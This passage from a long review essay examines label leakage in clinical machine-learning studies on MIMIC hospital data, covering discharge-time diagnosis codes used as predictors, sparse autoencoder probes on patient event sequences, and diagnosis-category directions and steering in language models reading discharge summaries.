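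The rankings described the models correctly but would mislead anyone who read them as causes of death. Palliative care has an odds ratio of 98 because dying patients receive it. If a hospital closed its palliative care service, the code would disappear but no deaths would be prevented. Sinusitis has an odds ratio of 37, though few people would believe it is among the deadliest conditions in a Boston hospital. Ramadan and colleagues say only that such entries are rare diagnoses and symptoms that were more common among the patients who died.

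Avian influenza is even stranger, with an odds ratio of 26. The code must have appeared in a few dozen admissions to pass the filter for rare codes, but one Boston hospital is very unlikely to have treated that many people for bird flu. The code probably covers something else, perhaps other strains of influenza recorded under it through miscoding or the conversion from ICD-10.

### Why the split did not expose the leak

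Ramadan and colleagues tested on later admissions and removed repeat patients. The first step can show whether a pattern lasts, and the second prevents overlap between the training and test data, but neither changes what each admission's record contains.

The intended task is to estimate P(Y | X₀), where Y is death during the stay and X₀ is what the hospital knows when the model is supposed to make its prediction. The models instead learned P(Y | X₁), where X₁ is the final list of codes, and the test set also supplied X₁. The test AUC is therefore a fair estimate of how well the models would do on new patients whose stays are over, but not of how well they would do on the intended task.

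An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose coders assign a palliative care code to 60% of the patients who die and 1% of those who survive. A classifier that looks only at this code has an AUC of

½ + ½ × (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.795

If coding habits stay the same, the classifier will also have an AUC of 0.795 next year and on patients it has never seen. On the day of admission, when no patient has been assigned the code yet, its AUC is 0.5. No split into training and test sets can reveal this gap, because the admissions in both sets include their final code lists. To reveal it, a researcher has to delete from the inputs everything that entered the record after the moment of prediction.

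Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, also predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-IV. They used each admission's own diagnosis and procedure codes, grouped into broad chapters, along with characteristics such as age and gender. They trained a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year. Performance fell across the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, so the test detected a change in how hospitals write codes. It could not have detected that the codes were finalised too late to be used for prediction, because this was true in all twelve years.

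Their study also raises a question about the date split in Ramadan and colleagues. To protect patients' identities, MIMIC-IV shifts each patient's dates and gives the true period only as a three-year range. Fernández-Narro and colleagues had to estimate the year of each admission and accepted an error of up to one year either way. Ramadan and colleagues do not explain in their methods section how they ordered the admissions. The leak would be present whichever dates they used, but if they sorted by the shifted dates, the training and test sets would come from much the same years, and the split would be a weaker test of whether the patterns last.

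### The corneal injury code

XGBoost's 17th most important code was superficial injury of the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. This injury is not fatal, and its code doesn't reveal that a patient died. Ramadan and colleagues tentatively suggest that clinicians record minor problems like this when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death.

If that is right, the problem is a coding artefact, not timing. The model would be using the clinician's attention to the eye, which depends on how the rest of the stay is going, and the eye injury itself would hardly matter. If the hospital had recorded the injury in the first hour and the model had received it then, the timing would be legitimate, but the code would still partly reflect whether the staff had more urgent things to write down. Here the label is death, so the artefact affects an input. In a study that used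 corneal injury as its label, the same recording habit would make the label partly a measure of how stable the patient was.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Gain has no sign, so the code's 17th place shows that it was useful to XGBoost but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk. The code could instead mark some of the sickest people in the hospital, because deeply sedated patients may not close their eyes fully and can injure their corneas. Its rank could also be partly due to chance. Gain is averaged over the times a code is used, so a rare code can rank high after one or two lucky splits, and XGBoost ranked a shoulder blade fracture fifth and spinal stenosis eighth.

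The explanation looks weaker still because the preprint gives the same account of minor complaints and stable patients for a different code in a different model, uncomplicated external haemorrhoids in the random forest. The account may describe a general habit of clinicians that covers both haemorrhoids and corneal diagnoses, or it may just be easy to offer for any mild diagnosis that appears in a ranking. One could check by testing whether minor diagnoses as a group are associated with survival after accounting for how ill the patients were on arrival.

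### How common the practice is

Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 published studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, 50 for each dataset. They searched Google Scholar in November 2024 and chose the studies with the most citations per year. Of the 100 studies, 92 predicted an event during the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes as inputs.

The documentation should have been enough to deter these researchers. The MIMIC-IV page *diagnoses_icd* states that the hospital bills diagnoses on discharge. The MIMIC-III page *The diagnoses_icd table* lists first among its important considerations that the codes date from the end of the stay. Ramadan and colleagues call this kind of statement an explicit warning against using the codes to predict outcomes of the same admission. That is slightly overstated, because both pages give only the timing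 and leave readers to work out the implications.

The 40.2% describes only 92 frequently cited studies of data from one hospital, though the article's summary box applies it to "published AI models" in general. The preprint called the review "systematic", but the published version uses the more modest "targeted". Ramadan and colleagues suspect that leakage is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, which outsiders can't check, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

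The review also counted the studies that used the codes but did not measure how much the codes affected their results. A study that added a diabetes code to fifty vital signs and blood tests counts the same as one that relied on a code for cardiac arrest. Using the codes is a fault, but it could have inflated a study's results by anything from nothing to a great deal, so the 40% figure is not the share of studies with invalid results.

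### Codes that doctors could have known at admission

Some diagnosis codes describe conditions known early in the stay, so a model that used only these would not rely on future information. Ramadan and colleagues point out that hospitals often carry over chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension from earlier visits, and that doctors usually know about a broken limb or a burn soon after the patient arrives. But MIMIC gives only the final list of codes for each stay, without times or a history of changes, so researchers have to guess which entries were available early.

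Researchers can avoid this problem by using only codes from earlier admissions, after checking that nobody revised them later in a dispute with an insurer. This excludes first-time patients, or at least leaves the model with no earlier codes to use for them. If a hospital keeps a time-stamped problem list (a running list of the patient's conditions), researchers can use that instead. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the computer system stored each entry, because other timestamps may show when something happened rather than when the record became available. They also want researchers to fix the moment of prediction in advance and publish a short statement of when each kind of input becomes available.

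Even with correct timestamps, researchers must judge which inputs leak the label. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), on which Ramadan and colleagues draw for their definition, argues that avoiding leakage takes more than excluding information from the future. If a doctor enters a do-not-resuscitate order on day three and the model makes its prediction on day four, the order is not future information. But a model that predicts death from that order mostly reproduces the doctors' existing judgment, and a high AUC would be little evidence that it could recognise a dying patient before they did.

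## Comparing sparse autoencoders with raw activations on patient records

Deleting the late entries in a record and rerunning the test can show whether those entries are inflating a score. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, which compares sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with the raw model activations they came from. SAE features predicted death better on complete patient histories, but the raw activations did as well or better when only the early part of each history was used.

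An SAE computes its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. If a simple probe scores higher on the features than on the raw activations, the SAE must have put some of that information into a form the probe can use more easily. The features may represent medical concepts, as supporters of SAEs hope, but they could also represent clues that the patient has already died.

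### The model, the features and the baseline

FlatASCEND is a small transformer with 14.5 million parameters. It takes a patient's history as input, in the form of a sequence of coded events and the time between them, and predicts the next event and when it will happen. Each event is a single token, such as a creatinine result in the top fifth of values, a drug, or a diagnosis of sepsis.

Sainsbury and colleagues trained one version on MIMIC-IV and another on INSPECT, a dataset of about 19,000 outpatients from Stanford. They also ran the MIMIC-IV version, without retraining it, on eICU, which covers about 200,000 intensive-care stays at 208 American hospitals.

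At every event, each layer of the model produces 384 numbers, h. The SAE turns them into 3,072 features:

z = TopK(Wh + b, 16)

TopK keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero, so training needs no separate penalty for using many features. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each feature over all events in a patient's history, then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict death from the 3,072 averages. They did the same with the 384 raw activations. The main comparison used layer 6, in the later part of the network.

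The baseline was a bag of tokens, which records each kind of event's share of a patient's history and ignores order and timing. Sainsbury and colleagues stripped this baseline of the token that marks a patient's death.

| Dataset | Part of the history used | SAE features | Raw activations | Bag of tokens | SAE minus raw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU | All | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 | +0.031 |
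| eICU | First 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 | −0.009 |
| MIMIC-IV | All | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 | +0.022 |
| MIMIC-IV | First 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 | −0.078 |
| INSPECT | All | 0.929 | 0.811 | 0.767 | +0.118 |
| INSPECT | First year, to predict death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 | −0.103 |

On eICU the two methods are roughly tied at 48 hours, with 95% intervals for AUC of 0.843–0.903 for the SAE features and 0.857–0.903 for the raw activations. The reversal is clearer on MIMIC-IV, although Sainsbury and colleagues had no stored intervals for that comparison and don't give the sample size. The SAE features also did worse than the bag of tokens there. The raw activations reached an AUC of 0.914, so they held useful information, and the SAE lost some of it or made it harder for the probe to use.

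### Why a patient's last days can favour the SAE

Sainsbury and colleagues attribute the high scores on full histories to events near the end of a stay, such as comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and a dying patient's laboratory results. When doctors conclude that treatment can no longer help, they may stop the drugs that support blood pressure, give morphine, and order fewer blood tests. The last tests before that decision may show several organs failing at once. A classifier with the full history can detect this pattern, but by the time the pattern appears, the staff already know that the patient is dying. This is temporal leakage, like that from the palliative care codes in Ramadan and colleagues.

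Late events explain why scores rise on full histories, and the averaging step probably explains why the SAE's scores rise most. Suppose a history has 500 events, and one SAE feature responds with strength 1 to a single telltale event and to nothing else. The feature's average is 0.002 for patients with that event and 0 for everyone else. This small difference separates the two groups perfectly, and a probe can give it a large weight. In the raw activations, the telltale event adds 1/500 of its own values to the averages, but the other 499 events contribute to the same 384 averages, so a linear probe may not be able to pick it out.

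This advantage would apply to any rare and distinctive event, whether a leak or a real early warning. Sainsbury and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that keeping only the largest features preserves distinct clinical events and discards small variations. But if the SAE's lead came from early warnings, it should have kept some of that lead at 48 hours.

The comfort-care explanation also has a gap, because the model's vocabulary has no category for care orders. *FlatASCEND* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026), the paper that introduced the model, describes the 220 tokens used for MIMIC-IV as 150 laboratory tokens, 32 classes of medication, 22 diagnoses and 16 demographic or special tokens. (The SAE study split some of the drug classes into individual drugs, which made 239 tokens.) A comfort-care order could therefore affect the input only through its consequences, such as more opioids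 and fewer tests, unless one of the 22 diagnosis tokens stands for palliative care. Sainsbury and colleagues did not test the explanation. They could have done so, for example, by deleting the opioid tokens from the last day and measuring how far the AUC fell.

### The death token

A much simpler explanation is that the full histories contained the answer. The vocabulary includes a death token, which the model learns to predict like any other event. The SAE study's bag-of-tokens baseline leaves this token out. For the SAE features and raw activations, the methods section describes running the full token sequence through the model but doesn't mention removing the death token. If the token was there, the full-history scores come from a label already in the input and are very weak evidence about comfort care.

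The gap on eICU fits this suspicion. The bag of tokens has a separate entry for every kind of event except death, so it should catch any other single event that reveals the outcome. But it scored 0.855, against 0.998 for the SAE features. The SAE's advantage therefore came from either the death token or something that a bag of tokens can't represent, such as a particular order of events.

The INSPECT result is evidence that the death token was absent, but only weak evidence. If every fatal history had contained the token, the SAE features should have scored close to 1 there as well, but they scored 0.929. The evidence is weak because Sainsbury and colleagues limited sequences to 1,024 tokens when training on INSPECT. If they did the same in this test, some long histories would have lost their endings, including any death token.

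The model could also have predicted the death. It is trained to predict the next event, so its activations just before a death token may encode a forecast of death even if the token is deleted. Settling the question would require rerunning the full histories without the token. The code is in a private repository, so outsiders currently have to ask Sainsbury and colleagues for access.

### What the restricted windows may still leak

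The restricted windows, which Sainsbury and colleagues call "leakage-safe", remove the end of most long stays. This improves on the usual practice, but whether the windows prevent leakage depends on details missing from the methods section.

The methods do not mention excluding patients who died within the first 48 hours. For these patients, the window includes their last hours and possibly the death token. The eICU sample had 266 deaths among 5,000 patients (5.3%), the same rate as in the whole dataset, as we would expect if nobody had been excluded for dying early.

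Diagnosis tokens are another problem because the codes in MIMIC-IV have no times. Sainsbury and colleagues had to choose where to place them in the sequence, but neither paper says where. If they put the codes at admission, the 48-hour window contains diagnoses that nobody had made yet, and if they put them at discharge, the window excludes them for everyone who stayed longer than two days. Diagnoses are only 1.5% of the tokens in MIMIC-IV, but a few codes can be enough to leak the label, as the cardiac arrest code did in Ramadan and colleagues' study.

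The MIMIC-IV data also seem to cover more than intensive care, although the paper labels them "ICU". Of the 425,000 admissions, 2.6% ended in death. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, extracted 46,140 intensive-care episodes from the same database, and 14.4% of those patients died. Many people on general wards go home within two days, so a 48-hour window can cover their whole stay. A short record would then mark a patient as a probable survivor. This could explain part of the raw activations' lead, because they predicted length of stay better than SAE features did. The methods section describes a baseline that uses only sequence length, which would have helped to check this, but the results tables omit it.

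### Other things that changed with the window

Even if the windows excluded all leaked information, a lower score would not measure leakage alone. Cutting a two-week stay to 48 hours also removes twelve days of legitimate information, including how the patient responded to treatment. Predicting a death ten days ahead is also harder than recognising one an hour away.

Those changes can explain why all the methods score lower, but not obviously why the SAE features lost the most. Between the full history and the restricted window, the SAE's AUC fell by 0.127 on eICU, 0.161 on MIMIC-IV and 0.232 on INSPECT, while the AUC for raw activations fell by 0.087, 0.061 and 0.011. One possible explanation unrelated to leakage is that the SAE learned its features from whole histories, so some of its 3,072 features may describe events that rarely occur in the first two days.

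A better test would compare the first 48 hours of each stay with a later stretch that contains the same number of events, for the same patients and outcome. If the SAE outperformed raw activations only in the later stretch, having more data could not explain the difference. Results for several windows would also help. Sainsbury and colleagues say they evaluated a 24-hour window on the intensive-care datasets, but their table gives only the 48-hour and full results.

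On INSPECT, the outcome changed along with the input. There were about 3 deaths with a 48-hour window, about 20 with one year, 41 in the main restricted test and 53 with full histories. This probably explains why the bag of tokens did slightly better on the restricted test (0.785) than on the full histories (0.767), since removing information alone should not improve the score. The 41 deaths within three years may also include the 20 or so from the first year. If so, about half of the patients who died did so during the observation period, and their records continue up to their deaths.

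Forty-one deaths are also too few for a precise comparison. A standard approximation gives margins of error of about ±0.09 for the SAE features' 0.697 and ±0.08 for the raw activations' 0.800, so the intervals overlap. The difference is somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests because both methods ranked the same patients, but the INSPECT results alone would not establish the reversal.

At 48 hours, the raw activations on eICU scored 0.880, against 0.827 for the bag of tokens. This also doesn't show that the model had learned about the patients' condition. Sainsbury and colleagues found that the transferred model was very bad at predicting eICU records. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next events higher probabilities, was 776. A model that gave all 220 tokens the same probability would have scored 220. The activations may have beaten the baseline because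 they contain information about the time between events, which the bag of tokens ignores and which Agniel and colleagues found to be highly predictive of survival. Sainsbury and colleagues did not test a copy of the model with random weights, which would receive the same times.

### The analysis of sparsity levels

On the full histories, SAE features were better for predicting death and raw activations were better for predicting length of stay. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore suggest that sparse features are better suited to distinct events and raw activations to continuous quantities.

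Sainsbury and colleagues repeated the INSPECT test with 64 and 128 features per event to check that the pattern didn't depend on keeping only 16. The SAE's AUC for death rose from 0.929 to 0.938 and then to 0.960, but its R² for length of stay (the share of the variation that the probe explains) fell from 0.133 to 0.069 and then to −0.152. The raw activations had an R² of 0.673. The researchers argue that if the pattern came from discarding too much information, keeping more features should have narrowed both gaps.

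All of these runs used full histories, so they can't show whether the pattern holds without late information. Leakage could produce the same trend in the mortality scores, because keeping more features per event gives the SAE more chances to preserve one that reveals the outcome. The length-of-stay task also leaks, because the model receives the time between events, and over a complete stay those times add up to the length of stay.

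The falling R² may also have a more ordinary cause. A negative R² means that the probe did worse than guessing the average for everyone, which often happens when a probe with thousands of inputs overfits its training data. (The paper describes 128 features as a third of the total. It is a third of the 384 raw activations, but only 4% of the 3,072 features.)

### Features that change from one training run to the next

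Sainsbury and colleagues trained the SAE on INSPECT three times with different random seeds and matched each feature to its closest counterpart in the other runs. At layer 6, only 21% of the features had a close match, defined as a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means two features point in the same direction. The share was 42.3% at the input layer, where many features detect one token.

An SAE can still produce a similar AUC on each training run, because different sets of features can carry much the same information. Sainsbury and colleagues report that their main findings appeared stable across the runs they examined, but they did not measure how much the scores varied. The low match rate is a bigger problem for claims about particular features. For example, the strongest single predictor of death in MIMIC-IV was a feature they describe as high troponin (a sign of heart damage) with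 a high white cell count. High troponin made up only 30% of its activations, and another training run might not produce the feature at all. They also don't say whether this ranking used full histories or restricted ones.

None of the mortality results show that the model uses these features. Sainsbury and colleagues intervened on features only in their experiments on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. They switched off features linked to slow clotting and measured whether the model still generated histories in which warfarin slowed clotting. In three of four experiments, the effect was larger than the average effect of switching off random features, but in all four it fell within the range of the random results.

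### Windows in other studies of clinical data

Two other studies from 2026 link SAE features to patients' outcomes, and both limit the time covered by the input. Yeo and colleagues studied models trained on 48-hour intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Their 135 variables are mostly measurements, drugs and fluids, with no diagnosis codes, which avoids the problem of codes without times.

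In one SAE trained on MIMIC-III, Yeo and colleagues examined the 479 features that were active in more than 1% of episodes. They compared death rates between patients with and without each feature active, and found a statistically significant association for 385 features. The odds of death were 6.63 times as high when a feature for poor circulation despite blood-pressure drugs was active, and 0.14 times as high when one for a stable acid-base balance was active. They counted a result as significant if its 95% interval excluded 1 and did not correct for the number of tests, so about 24 of the 479 could have passed by chance.

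The 48-hour limit keeps the end of a long stay out of the model's input, but the cohort description does not mention excluding patients who died within those 48 hours. If they were kept, their episodes would include the final decline. Morphine is also among the variables, so a feature could still detect a switch to comfort care on the second day.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the features mattered to the model's predictions. Removing the 26 features ranked most important changed the predicted probability of death by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 features removed in random order. This is better evidence that the model uses the features than a probe score would be.

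Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained SAEs on representations of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They linked the features to 141 diseases, not to death, and counted only diagnoses that appeared one to four years after the scan. The one-year gap excludes diagnoses recorded around the time of the scan. But the gap is based on the date of a diagnosis code, and as Holland and colleagues acknowledge, a patient may have had the disease for some time before anyone coded it. A feature that seems to predict a future disease may be detecting one that was already visible on the scan.

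Holland and colleagues also tested their findings at other hospitals, which can reveal coding artefacts that a time window can't remove. A feature for metastatic cancer in the radiology reports had 32 significant associations with later diagnoses. Of these, 26 replicated at one outside hospital and none at another, probably because of differences in coding practice, according to Holland and colleagues.

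## Looking for diagnosis categories inside language models

Information from the end of a hospital stay spoils a test when the model must predict the outcome of the stay, but not when researchers are studying how a model represents a finished document. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) gave complete discharge summaries to eleven language models and looked inside each for a direction matching each broad category of disease, using billing codes as labels. They conclude that all eleven models contain such directions, which they call "clinical concept centers", and that these respond to the patient's clinical situation rather than to the vocabulary of the note.

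A discharge summary normally lists the patient's diagnoses in a separate section, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues left that section in, so the input may contain the label.

### From discharge summaries to directions

The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their activations. Five are Qwen models and six are Gemma models, with between 4 and 30 billion parameters. Some have had extra training on medical text.

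The notes and codes come from MIMIC-IV. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used only the primary code of each stay, because the full list often includes codes copied from earlier stays or added for billing. They then grouped the codes into the 17 numbered chapters of ICD-9, since a model may not distinguish between thousands of specific codes. They capped each chapter at 1,000 notes, which left 8,617. They used one half to build the directions and choose settings (the selection half) and the other to measure the results (the evaluation half). For the largest models, they used a subset of 4,334 notes.

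At each layer, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a note to get one list of numbers, h. An SAE turned h into a list of features, z. In most cases this was an SAE that others had already trained for the model or for a close relative. The direction for chapter C is

v_C = W (mean of z for notes in C − mean of z for all other notes)

where W is the matrix that the SAE's decoder uses to turn features back into activations. The direction points from the average note outside the chapter towards the average note inside it. To score a note, one measures how far its h lies along v_C.

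Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested single SAE features. For each chapter, they found the feature that best ranked the chapter's notes above other notes, then measured its AUC on the evaluation half. At the best layer, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and from 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A logistic probe using all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models, so a single feature could do nearly as well as the probe in some models.

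The study took more precautions than many of its kind. It chose features on one half of the data and scored them on the other, which prevents a lucky choice from inflating the result. In one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the AUC was 0.881 with a split by note and 0.877 when all of a patient's notes had to be in the same half, so having the same patients in both halves explains very little of that score. The methods section describes a patient split throughout, but according to an appendix, the steering results used a split by note. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also trained a new SAE on one of the medical models. Its 17 directions closely resembled those from the borrowed SAE, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835. The agreement was much closer than Sainsbury and colleagues found between individual features, but both sets of directions came from notes with the same labels and would have picked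 up the same leak.

The paper reports no bag-of-words baseline, no test on copies of the models with random weights, and no run without the Discharge Diagnosis section.

### The diagnosis is usually in the text

According to an appendix to the paper, the prompts for its classification task contained every section of the discharge summary, including Discharge Diagnosis. The paper doesn't mention removing that section for the other tests.

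Nearly all of these notes probably have a Discharge Diagnosis section. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into tables and found text in this section for 98.9% of them. Clinicians write these sections and often separate the primary diagnosis from the secondary ones. In the older MIMIC-III, Searle and colleagues found that some lists mark the primary diagnosis and others only give a set of conditions.

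Suppose a note ends with "Primary: acute myocardial infarction. Secondary: type 2 diabetes, hypertension." The coder will probably choose a heart attack code as the primary one, which puts the note in the circulatory chapter. A classifier can predict that chapter from the word "infarction" without using the chest pain, the blood tests or the electrocardiogram described earlier.

Other researchers working with these notes have removed such statements. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) masked the discharge diagnosis and several other closing sections of MIMIC-IV notes, so that a model had to infer the diagnosis from the course of the stay. *VeriDx* (2026) used a language model to check each patient's initial presentation for an explicit final diagnosis, and deleted any it found. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) went further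 and kept only the sections containing information that clinicians would know at admission.

Some notes in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues may have lost the diagnosis section by accident, because most of the models had a limit of 8,192 tokens and longer notes were cut off at the end. The section tends to come late, and *Hierarchical Label-wise Attention Transformer Model for Explainable ICD Coding* (2022) moved it to the front of MIMIC-III notes to avoid losing it. Comparing notes that kept the section with notes that lost it would be an easy first check, though the longest notes probably describe more complicated patients. Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't report how many notes were too long.

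### Which checks could detect a stated label

A check can detect label leakage if a model whose features respond only to the name of the diagnosis would fail it.

| Check | What it can rule out | Result for a model that responds only to diagnosis names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Splitting by patient | Memorised patients | Pass, because the new patients' notes also name their diagnoses |
| Shuffling the chapter labels before building the directions | A procedure that finds useful directions even in arbitrary groups of notes | Pass, because the names no longer match the groups and the shuffled directions fail |
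| Testing a chapter's features on notes from the next chapter | Features that respond to any clinical note | Pass, because those notes name other diagnoses |
| Testing the features on short texts about sport, food or geography | Features that respond to any text | Pass, because those texts name no diagnoses |

The patient split and the shuffled labels therefore can't rule out a stated label. (Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the shuffled-label control for their steering experiment in detail but don't give a separate result for it.)

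Their most relevant check counted how many of the ten best features for each chapter became active on different kinds of text. A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated between 2.0 and 2.7 of the ten, depending on the Qwen model. A chapter title activated 1.3 to 2.9, a note from the neighbouring chapter 0.3 to 0.6, and non-clinical text almost none. They report that full notes activate all ten, and conclude that the features depend on the clinical narrative rather than on an isolated term.

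The figure of ten for full notes may be an assumption rather than a measurement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say it holds "by construction", because they chose the features for their high AUC on notes. But a feature can have a high AUC without being active on every note in its chapter.

Features that respond to names could also produce a drop from ten to about two. A note may use several terms for the same diagnosis, such as "myocardial infarction", "NSTEMI" and "heart attack", and different features may respond to different terms. The bare diagnosis uses only one. The same words may also activate different features when they follow a heading and two pages of cardiology text. The claim in the paper's abstract that the features fire "only on their aligned clinical narratives" is too strong, because two or more features did respond to the bare name.

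In an appendix on text generation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the chapter signal in one model, II-Medical-8B, "lights up on chapter-aligned diagnostic tokens". One would expect this from a direction that responds at least partly to vocabulary.

A direct test would be to run each note twice, with and without its diagnosis section, and compare the scores. If the AUC hardly changed, the section could not explain it.

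### Averaging and the earliest layers

The diagnosis section may affect the AUCs less than it first appears. These models process text from left to right, so a diagnosis near the end of a note can't affect the activations of earlier tokens. If a note has 2,000 tokens and the diagnosis begins 200 tokens before the end, 90% of the activations in the average are the same as they would be without that section. The remaining 10% could still make a difference, but averaging them with the rest dilutes their effect.

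But the diagnosis may also appear earlier. A doctor writing up a heart attack will probably mention it in the account of the hospital stay, along with the stents and drugs used to treat it. A bag-of-words classifier could use all these words too.

The results by layer are consistent with this explanation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the chapters were almost as easy to separate in the earliest layers as in later ones, which they interpret as a reusable circuit that runs through the whole network. But the early layers have combined little information from distant parts of a note, so their activations depend heavily on individual words and short phrases. Averaging these activations over a note gives something similar to a bag of words. If this average is enough to separate the chapters, the task may require little clinical reasoning.

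Early separability mainly shows that the AUC is a poor guide to where a model works out a diagnosis, or whether it does so at all. It doesn't prove that the later layers also rely on vocabulary, since they could reach the same AUC by combining symptoms and test results. It also doesn't show whether the early layers use the stated diagnosis or other telltale words, such as the name of an operation.

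### A similar study without the diagnosis section

*A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two of the missing tests on a related task. It also averaged activations over each input and trained linear probes on them, and its main model, MedGemma-27B, is closely related to one of the eleven models. It used 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions with the ten most common primary ICD-10 codes, grouped into seven categories such as infections, heart failure and chemotherapy. The input combined the patient's drugs and laboratory results with sections of the discharge summary, excluding the discharge diagnosis and the other closing sections.

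The probe predicted the correct category for 88.86% of the test admissions. To find out how much its accuracy depended on diagnoses named elsewhere, Liu and colleagues masked every keyword for the seven categories, such as "sepsis" and "heart failure", and retrained the probe. On a relaxed measure that also counts some closely related categories as correct, accuracy was 91.79% before masking and 92.18% after, a difference well within chance.

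This is good evidence that a probe can recover a broad diagnosis category when the text doesn't name the diagnosis. It also makes it more likely that the directions Vaidyanathan and colleagues found would still be there if the diagnosis section were removed. The masking also shows that removing the section does little by itself, since 96.5% of the admissions still contained at least one of the keywords, with about 93,000 occurrences in total.

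But Liu and colleagues also ran a bag-of-words baseline on the same unmasked input, giving extra weight to distinctive words. It was correct for 88.72% of admissions, almost the same as the probe. Their results by layer also suggest that the probe needed little more than the words themselves, since relaxed accuracy was already 88.42% in layer 2 of 62. A reader who saw only the probe's accuracy might credit the language model with understanding disease, even though a word count was about as accurate.

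The probe did score 8.3 points higher than the baseline on macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight however few patients it has. This could mean that the model's activations help with rare categories, but one of the seven categories, alcohol intoxication, had only seven test cases. A 58-point difference in that category alone would produce the whole gap.

Neither result applies directly to the 17 chapters. Chemotherapy, for example, is easy to recognise from the drugs, and the masking didn't remove the treatments that follow from a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues also report no bag-of-words result for the masked text, so we can't tell whether the language model would have outperformed bag-of-words with the names masked. They trained probes on raw activations and did not test SAE features.

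### Steering the models towards a chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also intervened on the directions to test whether the models use them. They gave each model a discharge summary followed by a list of 17 chapters, labelled A to Q, and asked for the letter of the chapter containing the principal diagnosis. They then added the direction for the correct chapter to the activations at the last token before the answer and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter. They chose the layer and strength on the selection half and measured the effect on the evaluation half.

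The probability rose by 0.041 to 0.069 in the four Qwen models that could do the task reasonably well. A fifth, II-Medical-8B, gave the same letter for about 98% of notes before steering, so its gain of 0.078 is hard to interpret. The effects were much smaller in the Gemma models. The table covers the eight models for which the paper gives the effect of random directions at the same layer and strength.

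| Model | Correct-letter probability before steering | Change with the chapter's direction (95% interval) | Change with random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 (0.065 to 0.074) | −0.025 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 (0.036 to 0.045) | −0.017 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 0.496 | +0.019 (0.015 to 0.023) | −0.006 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 0.443 | +0.015 (0.012 to 0.019) | +0.005 |
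| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 (0.005 to 0.006) | −0.035 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 (0.003 to 0.008) | +0.009 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 0.321 | +0.002 (−0.001 to 0.004) | −0.032 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 (−0.001 to 0.004) | +0.001 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the directions as "causally used across both families", but the evidence is strong for the Qwen models and weak for several Gemma models. Two of the intervals include zero, and in MedGemma-4B-it random directions helped slightly more than the correct one, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute to the SAE having come from the parent model. They also report a "chapter-specific" effect, which subtracts the change produced by random directions. For Gemma-3-27B-pt this effect is +0.033, but the chapter's direction improved the answer by only 0.002. Almost all of the effect comes from random directions making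 the answer worse.

The results also show that AUC is a poor guide to where a model uses information. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapters were almost equally separable at two sets of layers. Going from the weakest to the strongest setting changed the probability of the correct letter by 0.283 at one set, but by only 0.022 at the other, which had the highest AUC.

Steering can't establish what a direction represents. If a direction represents "this note contains a lot of cardiology vocabulary", adding it would still make a model more likely to answer "circulatory", because cardiology vocabulary is good evidence for that answer. The model would be using the direction, but it would not have inferred a heart attack from the symptoms.

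The stated diagnosis is also a bigger concern here than for the averaged activations. The model answers after the whole note, so at the last token it can use the diagnosis section directly and match the disease to a chapter.

In a second experiment, Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered three models as the models wrote diagnoses in their own words for 1,624 notes. Steering with the correct chapter's direction produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes, random directions did not help, and the wrong chapter's direction made the answers worse. This is evidence that the directions affect more than a choice of letters. A user would have to know the right chapter in advance to benefit, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that a hospital often does, because it knows which department is using the model.

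A test with assigned roles has a similar limitation. Telling a model to act as a specialist in the field of the correct chapter raised its accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points, but the researchers chose the specialty from the label, so the prompt hinted at the answer.

### The chapter table

Before steering, the models gave the correct letter an average probability of at most 0.581, which is surprisingly low for a question whose answer is usually in the note. The list of options may be part of the reason, since it contains an error that can be checked by comparing the paper's chapter table with the official ICD-9 list.

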